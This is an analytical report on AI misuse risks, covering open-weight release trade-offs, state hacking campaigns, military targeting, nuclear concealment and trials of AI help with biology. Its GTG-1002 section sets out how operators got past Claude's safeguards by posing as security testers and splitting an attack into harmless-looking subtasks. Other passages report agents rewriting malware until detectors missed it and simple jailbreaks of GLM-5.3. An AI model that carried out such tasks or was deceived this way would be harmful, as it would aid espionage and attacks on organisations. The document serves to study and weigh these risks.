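Open weights have benefits that a closed service can't fully match. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patients' data never leave the building. It can adapt the model to its own systems and pay only for the computing, and no company can change or withdraw a model the hospital depends on. AISI lists all these advantages and adds that some safety research requires access to the weights, including work by one of its own teams. Commey adds that open weights increase competition and make auditing easier. He also cites Meta's claim that developers can run its Llama 3.1 405B model for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but notes that Meta gains commercially when many people use its models.

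Wider access to models also has a security benefit. Thousands of volunteers and companies, in many languages and countries, maintain software that no AI laboratory has time to examine. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that restricted access leaves most of them out. American companies offer their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, but they can't know who will be attacked next. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. This single incident doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

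Publishing a model's weights, however, means permanently losing control of it. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection because people who have the weights can alter the model. Even without altering GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Weak safeguards still have some value because they deter people with little skill or patience.

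According to *The Next Web*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic named Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because he argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as an extortion gang can. He seems right about hospitals, but their slowness is also a problem for closed models, because hospitals will still be slow to adapt when an open model catches up.

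A release can't be undone, which is a good but not decisive reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, such as a break-in that the model would have prevented. And the harm from an old model tends to shrink as people fix the flaws it can find, though machines that nobody updates stay exposed for years.

### Who would get there anyway

Commey turns this argument into a mathematical model that divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a model or buy access through resellers. Ordinary defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect themselves and others. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.

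If a developer withholds its model, each group has to wait for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group without one has a constant chance of getting it at any moment, set by a rate called λ (lambda). The average wait is then 1/λ, and the probability of having a substitute by time t is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

An immediate release gives everyone the model, so it adds only what they would not have had anyway, which is e^(−λt) of the capability. The paper's starting values are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries (λS) and 0.70 for defenders (λD), or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to everyone, these are the results after one year:

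| Group | Rate per year | Share with a substitute | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Nearly 1 |

With these numbers, withholding the model sets back defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, and opportunistic attackers most of all. The argument for withholding therefore depends heavily on its effect on attackers with few other options. Commey also considers a rival state that already has an adequate substitute. In that case, withholding the model does not reduce the state's capability but does take a tool away from defenders, so only preventing harm by other attackers or reducing the risk of catastrophe could justify it.

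The table doesn't show whether release is a good idea, because a unit of capability may do more harm in one group's hands than it does good in another's. Suppose a unit does equal harm with either kind of attacker. Attackers together gain about 1.39 units and defenders 0.50, so for release to offset the harm it causes, each defender's unit would have to prevent about 2.8 times as much harm as an attacker's unit causes. That leaves out irreversibility, which would raise the figure, and benefits such as privacy and competition, which would lower it.

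The rates are assumptions, which Commey labels illustrative, and other values can reverse the result. With a rate of 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries' capability after a year and only 0.22 to the defenders'. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. The paper's own starting values make it slightly more useful to adversaries, which narrows the gap in the table to about 0.43 against 0.47.

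The rate λ depends on when a particular group can use something good enough for a particular job, while a capability lag measures the time between two releases. Treating a four-month lag as the wait would give a rate of 3 a year, and 95 percent of a group would have a substitute after one year, but the actual wait could be shorter or longer. A spy agency might steal a model before anyone releases a rival to it. A small electricity company might need another year after the release to put the open model to work. A model with a similar general score can also lack the ability in question, as Kimi K3 did in the browser test.

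Open releases also conflict with the model's assumption that the groups find their substitutes independently. When Z.AI published GLM-5.3, everyone, including opportunistic attackers, could download it on the same day. If open models keep arriving about half a year behind the frontier, a rate near zero for those attackers is too low. Withholding one company's model would then delay them by about half a year, plus the time they need to learn to use the substitute.

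Commey's full calculation compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, giving defenders the model first in 31.3 percent, keeping it closed in 18.3 percent and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Keeping the model closed was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with a narrower range and 32.3 percent with a wider one.

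### Giving defenders the model first

Defender-first access, which gives chosen defenders a model before its public release, is meant to keep the benefits of a release while reducing the danger. It creates a real head start only if the defenders both find the flaws and finish putting protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

Commey gives a formula for the chance of success. If defenders deploy protections at a rate μ (mu), adversaries find a substitute at the rate λS and the window lasts for a time τ (tau), the chance is:

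μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The last row of this table is Commey's own example, and the others apply his formula to different values.

| Average time to deploy | Adversaries' average wait | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | About 1 year | 5 months | 55% |
| 5 months | About 1 year | 12 months | 70% |
| 2 years | About 1 year | 5 months | 16% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

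The defenders' speed matters more here than the length of their head start. Defenders who need two years gain little from a five-month head start, and in the last case defenders would succeed only one time in nine even with an unlimited one.

Anthropic tried this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations in its Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They put the arrival of similarly capable open models about five months later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a jump in publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared. So defenders had several months in which they could find flaws on a scale that few attackers could match. It is harder to say how much safer this made anyone, because the count of flaws doesn't measure how many people installed the fixes.

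Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, since it shows them where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, which it did for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Kumari reports that in a similar test by Anthropic, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into an attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. A defender-first programme that finds thousands of flaws therefore also needs a way to get the fixes onto users' machines quickly.

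KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.AI planned to delay the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for more security checks, and to limit the most sensitive hacking functions at first to selected partners and verified users. Two weeks is enough time to test a model and fix some of its safeguards, but very little for outsiders to repair their software. With the rates in the first row of the table above, a two-week window gives a 9 percent chance of a head start.

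## What do hostile governments gain from AI?

Public evidence suggests that hostile governments have mainly gained speed and volume from AI. They do more of the spying, propaganda and weapons work they already did, and they need fewer people for it. Western security reports focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Of these, only China has companies that train models close to the frontier.

### Whose models they use

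China's hackers can avoid the safeguards on services such as Claude and ChatGPT by running capable open-weight models from Chinese companies, as Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* notes. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the magazine that China had already spent a decade training hackers, so AI adds to a large workforce. According to ynet's *גוגל*, which covers a September 2026 report by Google, the Chinese espionage group UNC6508 breaks into cloud accounts and runs open models there, at the victims' expense and where no AI provider can see its activity.

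Russia, Iran and North Korea have no comparable models of their own, so their operators mostly use American and Chinese ones. Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, argues in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* that state-backed attackers need access to advanced models but don't need to own them. This dependence gives American companies some leverage, because they can monitor and close accounts, but that leverage shrinks as open models improve.

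The most sophisticated Russian case is a spying operation that Anthropic described in September 2026 and calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operators set AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing flagged it. A new detection rule normally forces attackers to spend time and money, and this loop could shift most of that burden back to the defenders. The group also changed settings at companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send guests' traffic to its own servers, which tried to install malware on the guests' devices. Microsoft had described that method in a July report, which gives this part of the account some outside support.

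The Iranian hacking group APT42 has used Google's Gemini and other models to write deceptive emails and develop tools for attacks, according to ynet. LBC reports that Iranian-linked groups also used AI to research electricity infrastructure, which is far short of being able to shut it down. Iranian-aligned hackers did tamper with fuel-tank gauges at American sites in the first half of 2026, but TrendAI (2026) describes those as hands-on attacks and does not attribute them to AI.

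North Korea uses AI to get its people hired by foreign companies. Applicants send AI-written CVs, change their faces on camera and read out a chatbot's answers to technical questions. Those who get the job can earn money for the regime and may gain access to the employer's data. The regime has sent workers abroad under false names for years, but AI helps them hide signs that used to expose them, such as poor English or a face that didn't match the documents.

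### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of state hacking with AI is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

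The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It worked roughly like this:

1. A person chose the target. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences.
2. The system split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude.
3. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them.
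4. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
5. Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines, copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the use of the passwords and decided what to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure only the amount of work. Someone who picks the target and approves the break-in may do a tenth of it and still make most of the important decisions.

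Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. Its output included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's account warrants caution. The company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same attackers. Outside security researchers complained about this at the time. Anthropic could see what happened on its own service but not everything the group did elsewhere. It also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Claude as a tool for defenders. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

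The correction doesn't undermine the main finding, since several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing. A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison with what hackers could have done without Claude. The group mostly used free, widely available hacking tools, and a well-funded state team could have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude's help. Nobody outside the group knows how many, or how much longer it would have taken.

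### Attempts and results

Threat reports often list what attackers asked a model to do alongside what they achieved. The table separates the two for six cases, the first five from Anthropic and the last from LBC's account of TrendAI's research.

| Operation | What the operators attempted | What they are known to have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, China | Break-ins at about 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins and stolen data |
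| Group in Changsha, China | Attacks on about 50 organisations and a constant search for unknown software flaws | Student data from one company, access to a retailer's live systems, citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| GTG-20006, Russia | Spying on more than 20 organisations | Emails from at least eight organisations, software for a drone's vision system, over 300,000 national identity records |
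| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Pro-Russian news disguised as local journalism | Daily radio broadcasts; effect on opinion unknown |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Campaigns planned for 20 languages | Posts on several platforms; effect on opinion unknown |
| North Korean job applicants | Remote jobs under false identities | Use of AI in live interviews; number of jobs won because of it unknown |

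The Changsha group may not belong in a list of government operations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and Anthropic does not say that the Chinese state directed the group, although the material it collected matched the state's intelligence priorities.

AI made propaganda cheaper to produce but didn't bring it an audience. Anthropic found that most of the influence campaigns it disrupted, including privately run ones, drew little or no genuine engagement. Campaigns reached the most people where state media already had listeners and viewers. Anthropic matched one post on a Russian outlet's Moldovan channel to text from Claude, and that post got about 2,000 views.

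Broader surveys of hacking also suggest gradual change. ERTNews' *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки, предупреждават експерти* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found state-linked groups using AI mostly to speed up laborious jobs such as writing malware and building fake websites. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that of 832 accounts that misused Claude, state-linked or not, about 67 percent wrote malware, but only 6.5 percent used the model to help them move around inside a network they had broken into. However, TrendAI saw one China-aligned AI agent do this by itself, and says that states used AI in more stages of their attacks in early 2026 than in any earlier half-year it has tracked.

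The security company Trellix detected 41.4 percent less Chinese state activity between April and September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026). If AI had already multiplied the number of state attacks, one might expect security companies to detect more of them. But Trellix warns that the attackers may have changed targets or become harder to see, so the drop neither supports nor refutes claims of an AI-driven surge.

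### Targeting, drones and command

Armed forces use AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it. Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) treats Ukraine as the clearest example of a war used as a laboratory for military AI. The paper covers every kind of war except those between great powers.

Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister. Checking each target for one minute would take 200 hours a week, or about five full-time staff. At ten minutes each, it would take about 50 staff. A system like this moves the delay from finding targets to checking them, and a commander who is short of staff will be tempted to check less.

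Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise a target in the last phase of flight, which lets a drone finish its attack even if jamming cuts its link to the operator. This doesn't require a frontier model, so delaying a rival's access to one would do little to prevent it. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms, in which many drones coordinate an attack without human control.

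The four governments also help each other. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that about four-fifths of the most important electronic parts in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers for a Russian factory that makes Iranian Shahed-type drones. Iran applies lessons from how its designs perform in Ukraine to the systems it gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Much of what spreads this way is hardware and battlefield experience, which limits on AI models don't cover.

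AI in military command could be more dangerous than AI in a single drone because it could leave leaders less time to discover their mistakes. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and people had to assess each one to rule it out. If both sides rely on systems that recommend or start a response within seconds, an error may lead to an attack before anyone checks it. AI could also help by improving early warning and communication in a crisis. American and Chinese statements about human control of nuclear weapons cover only the most extreme part of the risk.

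Kempkey and colleagues describe how a smaller war could draw great powers into fighting each other:

Risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposing sides × chance that this escalates × (1 − chance of de-escalation)

A small change in the last factor can have a large effect. Suppose leaders defuse 99 percent of such crises. If faster weapons reduce that to 98 percent, the risk of war doubles. The real figure is hard to estimate from the Cold War, because its dozens of proxy wars led to no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

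Kempkey and colleagues consider it "close to certain" that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but "genuinely open" whether this makes war between great powers more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on massed tank attacks in Ukraine, and if AI favours the defender, governments have less reason to strike first. Spending on military AI is also well below the levels typical of an arms race, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom they cite. Arms races don't always end in war, though they are more dangerous between established rivals such as the United States and China. The researchers based their judgements on published research and historical cases, and say they are more confident about the direction of the effects than about their size.

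### Hiding or finding a nuclear weapons programme

Iran is the only one of the four governments not known to have nuclear weapons, so it and other states without them would gain most from help in hiding a nuclear programme. Producing uranium or plutonium is usually the hardest part to hide, because it tends to need large plants and leaves traces. AI could supply expertise that a state would otherwise have to recruit, replace some tests with simulations, and help design equipment whose parts a 3D printer could make. But inspectors and intelligence agencies could also use AI to search satellite images, spot suspicious purchases in trade records and tell nuclear tests from earthquakes.

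Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, turn this contest into a mathematical model. They give states' ability to hide a programme a score, P, and the outside world's ability to detect one another score, D. The hider's advantage is:

A = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so A starts at −30 and the detectors are well ahead. P then grows quickly and levels off near a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons but physical limits remain. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. The chance of detection is:

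0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4A))

This gives 98 percent when A is −10, 55 percent when A is 0 and 12 percent when A is +10. The model therefore behaves almost like a switch, and most of the risk depends on when P overtakes D.

Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret weapons programme, or 0.05 attempts a year in total. In some versions of the model, this rate can increase as much as fourfold as hiding a programme gets easier, because more states are tempted to try. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

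| Growth of hiding technology | Ordinary detection | Large early upgrades | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Large early upgrades, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles about every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubles about every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles about every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Ordinary detection improves modestly twice, in years 3 and 7. The large upgrades come in years 1, 3 and 6 and also make detection more sensitive to the gap between the scores. They nearly eliminate the risk if hiding technology improves slowly, but barely help in the fastest case unless more states are tempted. For the fastest case, Allison and Herzog favour limits on the technology itself and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

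The result in the bottom row follows partly from the numbers Allison and Herzog chose. Even the large upgrades raise D only to 82, while P can reach 120, so P must overtake D if hiding technology improves fast enough. The seven-month doubling comes from measures of AI progress, and better AI may not make a uranium plant easier to hide at the same pace. The scholar Montgomery, whom they cite, thinks states may struggle to use new technologies in nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is easier to adopt because it is widespread and many states will already have people who can use it.

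The model is meant for comparing policies, not for forecasting, and it leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. Its most useful finding is probably that when hiding technology is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size.

### Does a state that can already do harm gain much?

AI generally offers few new kinds of attack to a government that already has skilled hackers, spies and weapons laboratories, but it lets that government attack on a larger scale.

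In the GTG-1002 sequence described above, an operator who spent ten minutes on each four-hour job could in theory supervise 24 jobs at once. Checking Claude's work for false claims would lower that number, but one person could still cover many more targets than before. A strong state may also gain more in absolute terms than a weak one. A 20 percent improvement adds 20 successful break-ins a year for a state that already manages 100, while a weaker state that triples its total from two to six adds only four.

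Lower costs probably matter more to poorer governments, though rich ones benefit too. The savings extend beyond hacking to work that a clerk could do more slowly. For example, Anthropic banned a user who was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers and used Claude to look up prices for about 40 items per tender. The user's briefings explained how to send goods through a third country to get around European trade controls.

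AI's effect on deniability depends on where the model runs. When a lone criminal with AI can run an operation that once took a skilled team, investigators can no longer treat sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible. But a state that uses an American AI service leaves evidence with the company. The Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions while talking to Claude. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have received none of this.

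The evidence for new kinds of attack is the weakest. None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report depended on a technique new to defenders, though AI seems to help people find new flaws to exploit in familiar ways. One of the Changsha group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. In May, Google identified what it believed was the first case of attackers using AI to help turn an unknown flaw into an attack, according to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*.

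This evidence could understate what the most capable states are doing. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Mishcon de Reya says sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. An intelligence service that runs its own model and makes few mistakes would probably not appear in an American AI company's report.

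## What can terrorists and criminals do with AI that they could not do before?

So far, AI has mostly helped criminals and terrorists do things they already did. Fraudsters can now fake a colleague's face on a video call, and people with little training can produce working malware. No public evidence shows that AI has made a mass-casualty terrorist attack possible. The greatest fear is about biological weapons, where the evidence comes from experiments rather than attacks.

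### What attackers have done with AI

Fraud is the clearest case of AI changing the result of a crime. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and then paid out about $25 million. The employee had doubted the email that came before the call, so the fraud would probably have failed without the fake faces.

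With malware, AI seems to matter most to people who lack skill. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. A competent gang could have done this without AI by using more people. Anthropic also described a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write the harder parts of the software without Claude, and so might otherwise have had nothing to sell. The ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, sold for $400 to $1,200.

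Terrorists' use of AI is harder to judge. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants in West Africa had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. Boko Haram had been making bombs for about a decade before any of these chatbots existed, so the finding doesn't show that a particular attack depended on AI. There is also little public evidence that making propaganda easier to produce has brought terrorist groups more recruits.

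Lone attackers have consulted chatbots too. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet. US prosecutors say that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 used an AI chat program to research explosives, and that an accomplice supplied materials. In both cases the chatbot seems to have provided roughly what a search engine would have, and only the attacker died.

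Chan lists many other possibilities, from drones that find their own targets to software that rehearses an attack against a simulated defender. These are reasonable to prepare for, but most are forecasts.

### Why money and scientists were not enough for Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect with the $69 million sarin programme, also tried to make biological weapons, in work led by a man with graduate training in virology. In the early 1990s the sect tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. The anthrax it released in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines.

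Aum did better with chemistry, where it also had trained staff, but still fell far short of its plans. It built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin in large quantities but never got the plant working properly, and it made the sarin for its 1995 Tokyo attack in a hurry. Members released it on three commuter lines during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times.

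Aum had money, buildings and scientists, but still failed at choosing the right organism, making enough of a usable product and spreading it. Secrecy made this worse, because its scientists could not ask outside specialists what they were doing wrong. This is one problem AI might help such a group solve, since a capable chatbot without safeguards could point out a basic mistake without alerting the police. It would help less with broken equipment, neighbours' complaints about the smell or impatient leaders.

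One person with the right job can do more than a rich sect. The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he already had the organism and the skill, and needed little else.

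### What AI does for a beginner

In 2024, RAND published a red-team study that was the first well-known attempt to measure AI's help with biological weapons. Small teams played the attackers and planned a large biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two AI models. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. One model seemed to raise scores slightly and the other to lower them. The models refused many requests and are now long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

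Newer models can provide far more knowledge. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use such knowledge. In the study, 57 people worked on biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. Nearly 90 percent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

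The models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them, which suggests that the beginners did not know how to use them well or when to trust them. This matters more in a laboratory, where a beginner also has to handle cells and equipment.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had only the internet. With no instructions or teacher, both groups used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

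Four people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) and five in the group without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the result doesn't show that AI hinders people.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical similar task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit, though they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent. They did this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

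Other measures also suggest a small benefit from AI. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and the AI group came to think less of AI over the weeks.

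The trial had too few successes to detect anything but a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also varied in how they used the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately, which made the work easier than a real attempt would be.

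### Skill at the bench or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial participants' notebooks and chats and found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice, was not the cause of the poor results. Many people had taken the trial as proof that this lack keeps beginners from misusing biology. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before assembling them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded at the bench. According to the notebooks, 27 people had used the wrong pieces and four more the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 percent) did.

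Some of the people who chose wrongly would probably have failed at the lab work as well, so 41 percent is a generous estimate. Still, the mistakes came before any lab work began, and the models often gave the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, but the improved answers alone don't show that it would.

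Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. Hong's trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which experts had expected to be hard. But over 90 percent of both groups failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, though a patient attacker could take longer.

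Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one of the newer trials. The company asked novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and compared those who had an early version of its Beam model with those who had Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model described earlier. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for a developer deciding on a release, because anyone can already download it. But the study was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

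### What AI does for an expert

Trained biologists may be the more important group, because they already have the skills that the novices lacked. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI can help scientists from neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

Developers' own tests suggest that AI does help experts. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its report on the model's safety tests) describes a 33-person trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Anthropic's graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. In a 2025 trial with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, experts did about twice as well with AI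 on a virus reconstruction task.

These tests were done on paper, and no published trial seems to have measured how much AI adds to an expert's work at the bench. Its effect is therefore largely unmeasured for the most worrying kind of group, a few trained people with enough money for a laboratory, months to work and a current model. Aum had the people, the money and the time. Governments can learn little about such a group from a weak result in a novice trial, and they would be mistaken to wait for novices to succeed before worrying about experts.

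Some researchers worry more about specialised tools than about chatbots. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis. He expects this to change as developers improve models trained directly on DNA. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute published details of 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes. The viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments.

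Until recently, only specialists could operate such tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now do some of the design work themselves, which opens the tools to more people. Agents also let experts try many more designs than before. Someone still has to physically produce the design and show that it works, which is much harder to do in secret.

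### Nuclear and radiological weapons

AI helps terrorists least with nuclear weapons, because knowledge was never the main obstacle. Making bomb-grade uranium or plutonium takes an industrial effort that no terrorist group has managed, and governments guard existing stocks. A chatbot can explain physics that textbooks already cover, but it can't supply the material. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study of expert opinion, sums up AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". A group without bomb-grade material gains almost nothing from efficiency that would help a state with an existing programme.

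A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use such material, so it is easier to find than plutonium. The weapon would probably kill few people immediately, but it could contaminate part of a city and frighten many more people than it harmed. AI might help with planning or deceiving a supplier, but a thief would still have to get past security and handle material that could injure him.

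Bajema and Zarka also stress that more capability does not by itself lead to more attacks, because a group must also want such a weapon and prefer it to the alternatives. Most terrorists have chosen guns, knives, vehicles and ordinary bombs, which are cheap and effective.

### Why criminals may gain from hacking before terrorists do

Hacking lacks the physical barriers that slow the building of biological and nuclear weapons, so AI can help with more of the work. Criminals are likely to benefit first. They already have tools, accomplices and ways to collect and launder money, and a successful attack pays for the next one. They can also attack thousands of targets and profit from the few that fail to defend themselves.

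Terrorist groups usually want visible violence against a particular target, and stolen data or a locked computer frightens people much less than a bomb. To cause such violence by hacking, a group would have to do physical damage, for instance at a power station, which takes knowledge of that station's equipment and often some way to practise. Hacking could become more useful to terrorists if AI makes sabotage easier or if criminals sell them access. Criminals can also cause wide disruption without intending to. The gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 wanted a ransom, and the shutdown that followed caused fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States.

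The attacker's compute budget matters a great deal here, because a hacker can run the same model again and again. Suppose each attempt costs $46, like GLM-5.2's runs on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, and has the same small chance of success, independently of the others. If the chance per attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Budget | Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p is 0.1% | Chance if p is 1% |
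|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 21 | 2% | 19% |
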